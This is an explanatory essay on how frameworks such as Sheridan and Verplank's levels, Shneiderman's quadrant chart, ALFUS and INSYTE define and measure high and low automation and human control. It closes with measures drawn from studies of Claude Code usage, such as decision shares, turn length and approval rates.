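# Defining high and low levels of automation in different uses of AI

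## What "high" and "low" automation mean in human-centred AI

Human-centred AI is an approach to building AI systems around the people who use them. Its advocates want machines that extend what people can do and leave people answerable for the result. Several of its frameworks rate systems "high" or "low" on how much of the work the machine does and on how much control people keep over it. Designers use these ratings to choose between designs, and reviewers use them to compare systems that others have built. But different researchers often use different standards for what counts as "high" or "low".

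A passenger lift that runs on fixed rules is highly automated by one definition and barely automated by another. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2020) presents the lift as a success in both human control and automation. The passenger picks a floor and the machinery does the rest, including work that a human operator once did: it moves the car, opens the doors only at a floor and, in a building with several lifts, positions them according to the time of day and the number of passengers. In *Human-Centred Learning Analytics and AI in Education*, Alfredo, Echeverria and colleagues (2023) reserve "high" for systems that typically use machine learning or other AI techniques, and count a system that follows fixed rules as "low". Shneiderman's description focuses on the work that passed from the operator to the machine, while the education reviewers'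 classification depends largely on how sophisticated the technique is.

### The basic terms

Researchers have disagreed for decades about what "automation" means. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, traces the dispute in a report on aviation. An early definition, from Warren in 1956, was the "replacement of man by machine or use of machines to control machines". By 1980, Smith and Dieterly were complaining that every definition depended on the system its author had in mind. In 1991, Billings defined automation as "a process that controls a function or task without human intervention", a definition that became widely accepted. Read strictly, it fits a lift badly, because someone has to press a button first. Under a looser definition that avoids this problem, automation is a machine doing all or part of a task that a person did or could do.

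Autonomy is the extent to which a system operates without a person's involvement. Shneiderman often writes "automation/autonomy" as if they were the same. The National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) distinguishes them, reserving "autonomy" for equipment that combines several automated sequences with artificial intelligence so that it can work without an operator. A surgical robot, for example, does a good deal of automated work when it steadies and scales down a surgeon's every movement, but it has little autonomy because it does nothing unless the surgeon moves.

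Human control is a person's power to direct, change or stop what a system does. A person can have this power without using it. For example, a driver who lets cruise control hold the speed for an hour without touching the brake has control of the speed the whole time.

A level of automation is a position on an ordered scale of how work is divided between person and machine. The National Academies' definition adds that the level reflects "human control versus computer control of a given task". The word "versus" implies that one side gains what the other loses, and Shneiderman's argument centres on this assumption. The National Academies also warn that levels for other kinds of transport, including cars, do not apply directly to ships, because ships operate in a different environment.

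A threshold is the point on a measure where automation changes from low to high. Most scales and charts in this field have levels, or at least directions, but far fewer have thresholds.

### Ten levels and four stages

The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of undersea vehicles that a person operates from a distance, and in particular of their sensors and mechanical arms. Sheridan and Verplank wanted to know how the operator's job changes as the computer takes on more of it, in tasks such as searching for and recovering an object. Sheridan later wrote in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that they made the scale to counter people's tendency at the time to think of a system as either automated or not.

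The table below puts the ten levels in plain words, after the summary that Shneiderman reprints from a paper of 2000.

| Level | What the computer does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Makes every decision and takes every action |
| 2 | Lays out the full set of options | Chooses and acts |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Chooses and acts |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Accepts or rejects it, and acts |
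| 5 | Carries out its suggestion once the person approves | Approves or withholds approval |
| 6 | Carries out its suggestion after a short wait | May veto it during the wait |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Learns of the action afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | Has to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only when its own program calls for a report | May never learn of the action |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts | Has no part |

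The scale does not track the same quantity throughout. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how many options the computer offers. If the operator does nothing, the action is stopped at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. At levels 7 to 9 the computer acts regardless, and only its reporting to the operator varies. The numbers therefore give little more than an order. We cannot tell whether the step from 4 to 5 is larger or smaller than the step from 8 to 9, and an average of several systems' levels would mean very little.

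In *自動化レベル* ("Levels of Automation"), Inagaki (2018) also reports that in 1998 his group found a level missing from the list between 6 and 7, which he numbers 6.5 and describes as important in both theory and application. He points out that the list covers choosing an action and carrying it out, but not perceiving or understanding the situation. It would therefore barely reflect the automation in a system that collects and interprets data all day but leaves every decision to its users.

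*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. Each stage can be automated to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. A phone's navigation app, for example, gathers traffic data and works out the routes with almost no human help, recommends one route that the driver may refuse, and plays no part in steering. Because the app has a level for each stage, anyone who wants a single word for its automation has to combine the levels or pick the stage that matters most, and the choice of method can decide whether that word is "high" or "low".

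Neither scheme defines where "high" automation begins. Shneiderman's reprint of the ten levels labels level 10 "High" and level 1 "Low", but gives the eight levels between them no label. High automation could reasonably start at level 5, where the computer first carries out an action, at level 6, where it first acts without approval, or at level 7, where the human can no longer veto the action.

### Shneiderman's objection to the single line

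Shneiderman calls the ten-level list "mind-limiting" because it puts human control and computer automation at opposite ends of a single line. He argues that this leads designers to believe they must pick a point on the line, so that more automation always means less human control. He admits that his own textbooks repeated this idea. The engineers who wrote the standard levels for self-driving cars also adopted it. In his view, the four stages did not solve the problem, because full automation still appeared to be the goal at every stage.

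He also draws on critics who found the levels unhelpful in practice. People who supervise a highly autonomous machine often have to work harder to monitor it because they are unsure what it will do next, and their performance can suffer. A 2012 report for the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, judged levels of autonomy attractive as an idea but unproductive as the scientific basis for a development plan.

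As history, the charge is only partly fair, and it applies more to the list's later users than to its authors. Shneiderman writes that computer autonomy was a central goal of the 1978 list, but in his book Sheridan describes the list as an attempt to show that there are many positions between manual and automatic, not to guide design. In 2000, Sheridan remarked that people had taken the published levels "more seriously than were expected".

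On the ten-level list, the trade-off between automation and human control is true by definition. Each step up takes something away from the person: first the choice among many options, then the need for their approval, then the chance to veto, and finally any assurance of being told about the action. A designer cannot move a system from level 5 to level 7 and keep the approval step. Shneiderman's claim that high automation and high human control can go together therefore makes sense only if "automation" on his chart means something other than a position on that list.

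The level of automation probably means how much of the work the machine does. A lift does nearly all the work of moving people between floors, but the passengers still decide where they go. Shneiderman similarly told The Next Web (2022) that designers of phone cameras and navigation can combine high automation for some tasks with high human control for tasks that involve creativity or personal preference. This is a sensible account of a camera, but it weakens the case for measuring automation and control on separate axes. If the camera sets the exposure and the photographer chooses the composition, each task could still sit on a single scale from human control to automation, and "high on both" would only describe a mixture of tasks.

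Human control can be treated as a second axis, separate from automation, because a person can override what the machine does. A phone camera focuses by itself and sometimes focuses on a nearby bush when the photographer wanted the person behind it. The photographer can then touch the screen to move the focus. The machine does the work of focusing while the person has power over the result, on the same task at the same moment. Automation, meaning the work the machine does, and control, meaning the power to direct or stop it, can therefore rise together.

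The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Book Review* of Shneiderman's 2022 book agrees that his chart does not require a trade-off, but it labels one axis the "level of control of automation", which could blur the distinction between automation and human control. If the label means the control that the automation holds, then the person and the machine are again dividing a single amount of control between them.

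### The four quadrants

Shneiderman's two-dimensional framework is a square chart. Automation runs from low on the left to high on the right, and human control from low at the bottom to high at the top. Halving each axis gives four quadrants.

The lower-right quadrant combines high automation with low human control. He uses it for devices that must act faster than a person can: airbags, anti-lock brakes, pacemakers, implantable defibrillators and defensive weapons. Because failure can have such serious consequences, he asks for extremely careful design, extensive testing, and monitoring once the devices are in wide use. The quadrant also includes predictable, well-understood tasks, such as changing gear.

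The upper left, with high control and low automation, covers activities that people want to master for their own sake. His examples are playing the piano, riding a bicycle, baking, and playing with children. A machine that played the piano perfectly would defeat the purpose, although a student might still use software for practice or review.

Clocks and mousetraps sit at the lower left, where both properties are low, and so do land mines. Shneiderman passes over this quadrant quickly.

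He usually, but not always, aims for the upper right, which is high on both. He places the lift and the phone camera there. The camera sets aperture and focus, compensates for shaking hands and adjusts for difficult light, while the user sees a live preview, chooses the moment and the mode, and can edit the picture afterwards. He thinks that complex, poorly understood tasks in changing contexts need such designs.

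Beyond the quadrants, he marks two danger zones. One is excessive automation, and his main example is MCAS, the flight-control software of the Boeing 737 MAX. Angelique Taylor's *AI Designed With Humans in Mind* (2022), a review of Shneiderman's book, describes two crashes that killed 346 people, in which the software took readings from a faulty sensor and kept pushing the aircraft's nose down while the pilots tried to pull it up. The other zone is excessive human control, where people are free to make deadly mistakes. The remedy is usually an interlock, a device that blocks a dangerous action. Some cars will not start until the driver passes a breath test, and a jet's reverse thrusters will not engage until a gauge in the landing gear detects that the plane is on the ground.

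Interlocks trade human control for automation by design. This is consistent with Shneiderman's position that designers can often avoid this trade-off but sometimes should accept it.

### No rule for placing a system

The chart's axes run from low to high but have no units. Shneiderman gives no procedure for placing a system on either axis, and none can be inferred from his examples.

Once triggered, an airbag and a mousetrap each act on their own, too fast for anyone to step in. Both are plainly automation by Billings's definition. Shneiderman rates the airbag's automation high and the mousetrap's low, which may well match most people's intuition, but the reason is unclear. It could be the electronics, the quality of the sensing or the difficulty of the task. His examples of high automation combined with high control also include a simple thermostat, which is even harder to explain because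 it does little more than switch the heating on and off around a set temperature.

Some devices, such as anti-lock brakes, appear in two places. The paper first puts these brakes in the lower right of the chart, among devices that leave no time for human control, and later lists them among examples that combine high control with high automation. Both placements are defensible. The brake mechanism alone takes no instructions while it pulses the brakes, but it helps the driver keep traction, so the car and driver together can be rated high on both. The placement depends on whether one rates the component or the whole, which the chart doesn't specify.

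The placement of surgical robots also varies. In the 2020 paper, Shneiderman cites them as well-designed automation that gives surgeons finer control, which suggests the upper right. Taylor, in her account of the framework, gives surgery with the da Vinci robot as an example of a task suited to high control and low automation, which is the upper left. The first placement looks right if one counts the machine's mechanical work, and the second if one counts decisions, since the surgeon makes them.

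The danger zones have no measured boundary either. MCAS did one narrow job, and Shneiderman calls it excessive because it relied on a single sensor, the manual did not mention it, and pilots were not trained to override it. These are serious faults, but the first concerns reliability and the other two concern human control, not the amount of automation. The example might therefore belong at the bottom of the chart as much as at its far right. An engineer could not have used the chart before the crashes to tell that the system had crossed from high automation into too much.

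One of his examples comes close to a method. He takes a single task, pain relief for a hospital patient, and sketches a design for each quadrant:

- A drip that delivers a fixed dose at regular times is low on both axes.
- A machine that chooses doses from body sensors, the time of day and the patient's activity is high on automation and low on control.
- A trigger that the patient squeezes for more medication is high on control and low on automation. An interlock blocks further doses for typically 6 to 10 minutes and caps the total over one to four hours.
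- A trigger combined with sensors and machine learning, which fit the dose to the patient and the disease, is high on both. Patients can find out why the machine limits their medication, and staff in a control centre watch over hundreds of the devices.

The comparison works because the task stays the same, and the second design clearly automates more than the first. The examples also hint at a criterion, since only the two highly automated designs use data to choose a dose. But this criterion works poorly for other devices, because the thermostat would meet it and so, arguably, would the mousetrap, which responds to the weight of the mouse. Ranking four pain-relief devices against each other also doesn't help to decide whether any of them is more automated than a lift.

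This may not matter much for Shneiderman's own purpose. He wanted designers to stop assuming that they had to give up control to gain automation, and a rough chart with four quadrants is enough to make them consider a design they had overlooked. But when other people use the chart to classify existing systems, count how many fall in each quadrant, or set a target, raters need to agree on where the middle is.

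Shneiderman acknowledges this gap in the paper's closing section, where he calls for "objective measures of the levels of control and autonomy, tied to diverse tasks". He expects these to lead to better guidelines, evaluations and theories. The phrase "tied to diverse tasks" suggests that he did not expect one universal scale. Later that year, in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence: Three Fresh Ideas*, he again left validation of the framework to quantitative and qualitative research. Others have continued to use it in the meantime. For example, *Rethinking Generative AI Literacy* (2026), a framework for training schoolteachers, treats control and automation as independent and aims for high levels of both. Teachers who follow that advice need a way to tell whether a classroom tool has a high level of either.

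Defining the levels requires four choices, all of which arise with the lift. The first is what to rate, which could be the doors, one car, or a whole bank of lifts together with its passengers and maintenance staff. The second is what to measure, which could be the share of the work that the machinery does, how long it runs without a person, or how sophisticated its control software is. The third is how much of that quantity counts as high. The fourth is how to check the rating, so that a second person with the same information can reach the same answer or show that the first rater was wrong.

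## Specify the task, the person and the form of the rating

A level of automation applies to a task done under stated operating conditions, meaning the places, times and circumstances for which the rating holds. Most products do several tasks, and people and machines divide the work differently in each, so a single level for a whole product either averages different tasks or covers only one of them.

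The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) objects to the idea that engineers can design a class of military vehicles to operate at one level of autonomy for an entire mission. A drone might take off and land by itself, for example, while its operator makes every decision about where to look. Bornstein's *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (2015) repeats a definition that avoids this problem by tying autonomy to a single action, which the machine either performs automatically or controls on its own within set limits.

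### What to settle before rating

The rater has to say which task they are rating and how large it is. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework Volume II* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) explains how to divide the tasks of robots and other unmanned vehicles into smaller ones, which engineers call task decomposition. Each task should have a clear start and finish, completing all the subtasks should complete the parent task, and the subtasks should resemble those that people already recognise. In driving, staying in lane and turning right are mid-level tasks, while setting the steering angle and throttle position are lower-level ones.

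A rater can stop dividing a task when a further split would not change the rating. "Turning right" may still need splitting, because a car can automate the steering but leave the driver to judge whether the gap in traffic is big enough. Huang and colleagues add that the right way to divide a task can depend on the machine, because people and machines may do the same job differently. To compare two designs fairly, a rater therefore needs a list of subtasks that fits both.

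A rating should also specify whose involvement counts. This could be the user, a supervisor or someone on whom the system acts. Porter, Calinescu and colleagues, in *INSYTE*, had sixteen researchers and practitioners try out a classification scheme, and one asked whether the user of a clinical decision-support tool was part of the system. The answer can reverse the rating, because the tool only advises a clinician who is outside the system, while a system that includes the clinician reaches a diagnosis with no outside help and looks fully automated.

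The time span matters because many measures divide the time a person spends working by the length of the job. Suppose a worker spends 15 minutes setting up a robot, which then runs alone for 45 minutes. The worker's share is zero if the clock starts when the robot moves off, but a quarter if it starts with the setup.

A rating is also incomplete if it leaves out operating conditions such as terrain. Huang and colleagues point out that a light vehicle may cross clay easily until heavy rain makes the ground almost impassable. A large vehicle can cross a wide ditch that would stop a small one, but it may not fit over a narrow bridge, so neither is better at crossing obstacles in general.

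Finally, the rater has to choose whether to rate a system's design or its actual use. Porter and colleagues tell raters to score a system as its makers intend it to operate. Raters can then score it before anyone uses it, but actual use can differ from the design. Tesla, for instance, states that its Autopilot features require active supervision by the driver, but Shneiderman objects that its designers let drivers ignore warnings to pay attention. Someone rating the design would count the driver's supervision in full, while someone rating actual use would have to find out how much supervision takes place. When both ratings are available, it is worth recording the difference between them because it may reveal a risk that neither rating shows alone.

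A complete description of what the rater is rating might be "choosing the time and size of each dose of pain relief, from the patient's request to delivery, on a surgical ward, as designed, counting the patient's involvement". This is clumsy, but a second rater could work from it.

### The pain pump from three positions

Shneiderman's four designs for pain relief show how much a rating of automation depends on which person is considered. He gives low ratings to the fixed drip and the plain trigger, and high ratings to the two designs that use sensors. He does not say whose involvement he is counting, and he does not mention nurses. In ordinary hospital practice, a clinician prescribes the dose and its limits, and a nurse sets up the pump and checks on the patient.

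The table below rates how automated one task is from each person's position. The task is deciding when the patient gets a dose and how large it is. Automation is high for a person who has no part in deciding individual doses.

| Design | Patient | Nurse | Control-centre staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed drip | High: doses arrive whatever the patient does | Low: staff fix the amount and the times | No control centre |
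| Machine that chooses doses from sensor data | High | High once the machine is running | No control centre |
| Trigger with an interlock | Low when a dose is available, high during a lockout | High once the limits are in place | No control centre |
| Trigger with sensors and machine learning | Mixed: the patient asks, the machine sets the dose | High once the machine is running | High for doses, low for dealing with failures |

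For the patient, the fixed drip is as automated as the machine that sets its own doses, because the patient has no part in running either. Shneiderman's low rating for the drip makes sense only from the staff's point of view, because they have already made every decision that the drip carries out.

With the plain trigger, the nurse has little to do with each dose, but the pump has not taken over all of the nurse's work. The patient now decides when to ask. A measure based only on how little the nurse does would count this as automation, even though much of the work has passed to the patient.

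The interlock also makes the patient's control depend on the time since the last dose. A lockout of 6 minutes allows about ten doses an hour, and one of 10 minutes allows about six. The cap on the total over one to four hours may reduce the number further. A patient who takes every available dose will spend almost the whole hour locked out, when squeezing the trigger has no effect. Shneiderman's "high human control" fits a patient who needs a dose every half hour fairly well, but fits one in severe pain much less well. From the perspective of the clinician who prescribed the limits, the pump is following the clinician's instructions during the lockout.

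In the design with a control centre, staff also deal with power cuts and other failures, and review the records. One person watching 200 pumps has an average of 18 seconds an hour for each, so each pump gets almost no human involvement even though watching them all is a full-time job.

Which of these positions is correct depends on the purpose of the rating. A study of patients' control over their own treatment should count the patient's involvement, while a staffing plan should count the nurse's. Readers can misinterpret a rating if they assume the rater counted a different person's involvement.

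### The argument over abandoning levels

Some critics think levels won't be useful however carefully the task is specified. The Defense Science Board task force rejected levels based on its review of many Pentagon-funded studies. The task force thought these studies did harm because they focused on the machine and neglected how the machine and its operator work together. It also rejected the suggestion that machine intelligence comes in discrete levels.

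The task force proposed that designers instead state which mental work the person does and which the computer does. This division could change with the phase of the mission and with the "cognitive echelon", which Bornstein explains as the scope of control. For example, the operator of a single drone might share work with the computer differently from the commander of a whole group. The framework would also set out the trade-offs between designs.

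Bradshaw and colleagues gave a similar warning in *The Seven Deadly Myths of Autonomous Systems* (2013), arguing in a passage Shneiderman quotes that myths about autonomy do harm directly and also "engender a host of other serious misconceptions". Johnson, one of Bradshaw's co-authors, has worked with others on an alternative to levels that starts from interdependence, meaning what the person and the machine need from each other during a task. A car that steers well but doesn't warn the driver before returning control could be rated at a high level and still be hard to work with. Shneiderman also dislikes levels but disagrees with this alternative. He denies that computers are teammates or "co-active partners", and wants designers to treat them as tools that support people.

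Endsley defended levels of automation in a 2018 article, *Level of Automation Forms a Key Aspect of Autonomy Design*. Porter and colleagues have many criticisms of single levels, but they cite her work when they say that levels help people compare systems, plan development and discuss which functions to give to a machine.

The Defense Science Board's alternative partly supports Endsley. If a designer writes that the computer plans a route and the operator must approve it, they have in effect assigned route planning to level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's list. The Board's criticism is a strong argument against giving a whole vehicle one level, but it does not rule out giving each function its own level. The argument from interdependence is harder to answer, because even an accurate level for a single task does not show whether the operator can predict what the machine will do next.

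eVTOL News, an aviation publication, argues that levels fail even for a single task: either a system does the task autonomously or someone supervises it. This is too strict. A yes-or-no rating would treat levels 5 and 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's list alike, because both have a supervisor. It would discard the difference between waiting for approval and waiting for a veto, which matters most when the supervisor is not paying attention.

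### ALFUS: three scores instead of one

A profile gives a system several separate scores instead of a single level. An early example is ALFUS, which Huang and colleagues describe. A working group under the US National Institute of Standards and Technology began developing it in 2003 for unmanned vehicles on land, at sea and in the air. The group started from the example of a washing machine, which needs no human help during a wash. A scale of human involvement alone would rate the machine as highly autonomous, which the group thought absurd.

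ALFUS has three axes: human independence, mission complexity and environmental complexity. The ALFUS group originally called the third axis "environmental difficulty", but decided that "difficulty" was too subjective. Huang and colleagues use "autonomy" to mean a system's own ability to sense, plan and act. This is close to capability, which is what a system can do when tested, not how much it is allowed to do alone. They reserve "autonomy level" for human independence, and treat the other two axes as its context.

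Each axis combines several measures. Human independence includes the share of mission time an operator spends interacting with the machine, the share of the plan a person prepares in advance, and the kind of instruction the person gives, from assigning a whole mission to controlling individual motors. Mission complexity includes the number of subtasks, cooperation with other machines, and the ability to replan.

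The group proposed measuring environmental complexity by dividing the number of moves a robot could make by the number that would serve its mission. In an open field every move serves the mission, so the ratio is 1. If only two of ten possible moves do, it is 5, and if none do, it is infinite. The group added a separate estimate of difficulty because a wide bridge and a narrow one may offer the same choices, but the narrow one is much harder to cross.

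The scores run from 0 to 10. The table below condenses the group's summary of the levels.

| Score | Human independence | Mission complexity | Environmental complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Almost no human interaction | Teams of teams, planning fully in real time | Lowest margin for error, highest risk |
| 7–9 | Person sets strategic goals, interacts 6–35% of the time | Team missions, much real-time planning | Highly changeable, complex, hostile |
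| 4–6 | Person sets tactical goals and approves decisions, 36–65% | Single-vehicle tasks, limited real-time planning | Changeable but simple, medium risk |
| 1–3 | Person decides and provides waypoints, 66–95% | Tasks for parts of a vehicle | Static and simple, low risk |
| 0 | Remote control | Simplest tasks | Static and simple |

The table by Huang and colleagues can be used to score a real machine roughly, though they do not score one in full themselves. SCANNER, which Porter and colleagues use as a worked example, is a good candidate. It is a four-wheeled robot that inspects solar farms for dirt, damage and weeds. Its third version receives an unordered set of waypoints, plans a route between them, avoids obstacles and calls for help in an emergency. Nobody watches it in real time, but an operator reviews its data after each mission.

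The robot's mission complexity is about 5, since it is a single vehicle that does some of its own planning. Its environmental complexity is also about 5, because animals and maintenance workers move around a site it has already mapped. Human independence is much harder to score. Judged by interaction time, the robot scores 10, or close to it. It also tells people when it needs help, which scores 7 to 9, say 8. But a person supplies its waypoints, which scores 1 to 3 in the table, say 2. The average of 10, 8 and 2 is about 7.

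The resulting profile is 5, 5 and 7. A single score of 6 would hide that the robot works almost alone but on a job of only moderate difficulty. Even the 7 is misleading, because it combines near-total independence during the mission with heavy reliance on people beforehand. Anyone deciding how many operators to employ needs to know how much the robot relies on people at each stage.

Huang and colleagues report their group's general view that a single combined score is over-simplified. They give three possible designs that score 5, 5 and 5; 2, 5 and 8; and 7, 2 and 6 for mission, environment and independence. Each design totals 15, although the three would suit very different jobs. The group also warned that an average can be wrong within one axis. A vehicle with poor perception cannot carry out complex manoeuvres however well it plans, so the lower of its perception and planning scores may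 be a better guide than their average.

Huang and colleagues also leave open whether the weights should add up to a fixed total, so two teams could publish different scores from the same measurements. In one illustration, a subtask scores 6 on a measure with a weight of 1 and 8 on a measure with a weight of 1.2. The group adds the weighted scores and divides by 2, the number of measures, to get 7.8. Dividing by the total weight, as in an ordinary weighted average, would give 7.1. Under the group's method, two perfect scores of 10 would produce 11.

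### INSYTE: eight scores and no total

INSYTE, from a team based mainly at the University of York, goes further in separating the scores. It has eight dimensions, each scored from 0 to 5, which the rater plots on a chart with eight spokes. Porter and colleagues designed it for any AI system, including software with no body, and they ask raters to write down a reason for every score. The table gives their scores for four versions of the solar-farm robot. Version 1 follows waypoints in a fixed order, version 2 plans its own route between them, version 3 does the same without anyone watching, and version 4 receives only the outline of an area to inspect.

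| Dimension | What a high score means | V1 | V2 | V3 | V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | Designers gave goals, not step-by-step rules | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Adaptiveness | It copes with uncertainty and change | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Breadth | It does many types of task | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Depth | Its tasks have many complex steps | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Environmental diversity | It deals with many kinds of things and people | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
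| Environmental dynamism | Its surroundings change often, fast or greatly | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Independence from intervention | People rarely need to step in | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Independence from oversight | People rarely need to watch or check | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Versions 1 and 2 have the same scores for both kinds of independence, so a level based on human involvement would be the same for both, even though version 2 works out its own route and handles more varied surroundings. Between versions 2 and 3, the robot's functions stay the same, but the operator stops watching in real time. A level based on what the machine can do would not reflect this change, which may matter more for safety than any improvement in route planning.

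INSYTE improves on ALFUS most clearly by separating intervention from oversight. An operator who watches a robot all day and never touches the controls does a lot of work. Under ALFUS, the share of time this operator spends interacting depends on whether watching counts as interaction. Huang and colleagues suggested that later work might split interaction time into acting, monitoring and gathering data, but did not split it themselves.

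The INSYTE scores still depend on judgement. Porter and colleagues give versions 2 and 3 different scores for underspecification but record word-for-word the same reasons for both. Either one score is wrong or the reasons leave something out. Because the reasons are written down, readers can at least see the discrepancy, which they could not do from a level alone.

A profile can also mislead if it covers a whole product. Porter and colleagues score four versions of CLARA, an assistant that telephones patients, for example to check for complications after an operation. The most advanced version can also order tests, book scans and prescribe medicine. It scores 5 for independence from intervention, which should mean that it works without any human intervention in all its intended uses, but a clinician has to sign off the actions that follow the call. The score is reasonable for the conversation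 but not for the prescription, and a separate profile for each task would have shown this difference.

Averaging the eight scores would also be a mistake, because the system that needs more human supervision can get the higher average. Porter and colleagues also rate two driving components, an automatic emergency brake that averages 1.9 and a system for crossing complex junctions that averages 3.6. The emergency brake acts by itself, while the junction system is at an early stage of development and a person has to monitor it continuously. The junction system's average is high because its work and surroundings are difficult, but it scores only 1 for independence from intervention and 0 for independence from oversight.

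Six levels on eight dimensions allow 1,679,616 profiles, and many of them have no natural order. If one system scores higher on adaptiveness and another on independence, you cannot tell from their profiles alone which is more automated. Someone who needs a single answer, perhaps because a rule applies only to highly automated systems, still has to decide which scores count.

A single level is often enough when the task, the person and the conditions are fixed and the only question is whether the machine needs approval before it acts. A profile of eight scores is more useful for comparing systems that do different work, or for finding combinations that make supervision difficult, such as complex decisions in fast-changing surroundings. Only the two independence scores describe how far people are involved. The other six describe what the system can do, how its designers specified it and where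 it works, so a high score on any of them is not evidence of high automation.

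## Choose what to measure

A rater who has settled the task, the person and the conditions still has to decide what to count, such as the decisions the machine makes, the minutes it runs alone or the times someone steps in. These plausible measures of automation can move in opposite directions, even when the same people use the same product.

The table below gives a counting rule for each of six measures. A session is one continuous piece of work with a system, and an action is a single step within it, such as editing a file or sending a message. The last column gives something that can change the result even when the division of work between the person and the machine stays the same.

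| Measure | Counting rule | What else can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Stages covered | Stages the machine completes alone ÷ 4 | Counting a borderline stage as complete |
| Share of decisions | Decisions the machine makes ÷ all decisions in the task | Listing small decisions separately |
| Running time | Minutes from the person's last input until the machine stops | A faster or slower machine |
| Interventions | Times a person steps in ÷ number of sessions | Longer or shorter sessions |
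| Advance approval | Actions the machine may take without asking each time ÷ all actions | Bundling several actions into one |
| Technical sophistication | Fixed rules count as low, machine learning as high | A new technique for the same job |

Counting the automated stages takes the least effort. A phone's navigation app scores 2 out of 4, because the driver still accepts the route and steers. A thermostat scores 4 out of 4, because it reads the temperature, compares it with the setting, chooses whether to heat the room and switches the boiler on. This may be why Shneiderman rates the thermostat's automation high. But the count leaves out how much work each stage involves, so a thermostat gets the same score as a power station that runs without staff.

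### Why sophistication is the wrong measure

Unlike the other measures in the table, technical sophistication describes the method a machine uses, not how much of the work it does. Suppose a school has a program that marks multiple-choice tests from an answer key, and replaces it with a neural network that reads the same sheets and gives the same marks. The teacher does none of the marking in either case, but under the rule that Alfredo and colleagues used for educational systems, automation has gone from low to high.

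The rule can also reverse a ranking. The school might buy a machine-learning system that suggests a mark for each essay, with the teacher reading every essay before confirming the mark. Under the rule, this system is highly automated and the answer-key program is not, although the system leaves the teacher with a lot of work and the program needs no teacher at all.

Reviewers may find the rule convenient because published descriptions usually name a system's technique, even if they leave out who did what. The technique is also worth recording because people may find it harder to predict what a learned system will do, which affects how closely they need to supervise it. But the technique belongs in a separate column from automation.

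### Counting who makes the decisions

The share of decisions comes closest to the definition of automation as a machine doing work that a person did or could do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) uses this measure to study Claude Code, an AI agent for programming. An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. The study covers about 400,000 sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026.

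A language model read each session and listed the meaningful decisions in it. The model sorted these into planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, and execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. It then attributed each decision to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions.

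A session with these averages has low automation in planning, where Claude makes 30% of the decisions, and high automation in execution, where it makes 80%. A single combined figure can hide this difference, and it also changes with the mix of planning and execution decisions. At these rates, in a hypothetical session with 10 planning decisions and 40 execution decisions, Claude would make 3 and 32 of them, or 70% of the total. In another with 20 planning decisions and 5 execution decisions, it would make 6 and 4, or 40%.

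A simple count also gives choosing what to build the same weight as choosing a file name. If each planning decision in the first session counted ten times as much as an execution decision, Claude's share would fall from 70% to 44%. No standard weights exist, so it is safer to report Claude's shares of planning and execution decisions separately.

The attributions are hard to check. Anthropic reports that its classifiers agreed with a stronger reference model on most sessions, but that sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to be treated as correct. The study also leaves out non-interactive use, where no one exchanges messages with the agent as it works. This is a substantial part of the activity, so the averages probably understate how much Claude decides across all uses of the product.

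The same study counted how many actions each instruction sets off, which is easier to record but harder to interpret. The average was around 10. When users made more than 80% of the execution decisions, Claude still took about eight actions per instruction, and when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions, it took about 16. The count was also higher for users with more expertise in the task. A typical instruction set off about five actions in novices' sessions and 12 in experts'. An expert may get a long chain of actions from one message because the message already settles the important choices.

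### Running time, approvals and interruptions

An earlier Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), measured running time in Claude Code by the turn. A turn begins when Claude starts work and ends when Claude finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then declined somewhat. At that peak it was about sixty times the median, so a report that gave only one of these figures would misrepresent how people used the product.

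Turn length also depends on the machine's speed. Anthropic offers a mode in which one of its models produces output 2.5 times as fast. If a 45-minute turn were spent entirely on producing output, this mode would cut it to 18 minutes, even though the user would have handed over the same amount of work.

The counting rule has to define when timing stops. *AI Agent Autonomy*, by the software vendor Jellyfish Research, defines a turn as a run of consecutive interactions between one human input and the next. A rater who timed the whole interval between inputs could count an hour of idle time, while the user was at lunch, as independent work.

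Running time is a poor measure of the user's workload when several agents work at once. Researchers at OpenAI often run agents this way, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). If a person runs four agents side by side for half an hour, each has a running time of 30 minutes, whether the person watches them or does something else.

Claude Code asks the user to approve each action unless the user changes the setting. In the February study, users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. Experienced users therefore automate more of the work if we measure approvals, but seem to automate less if we measure interruptions.

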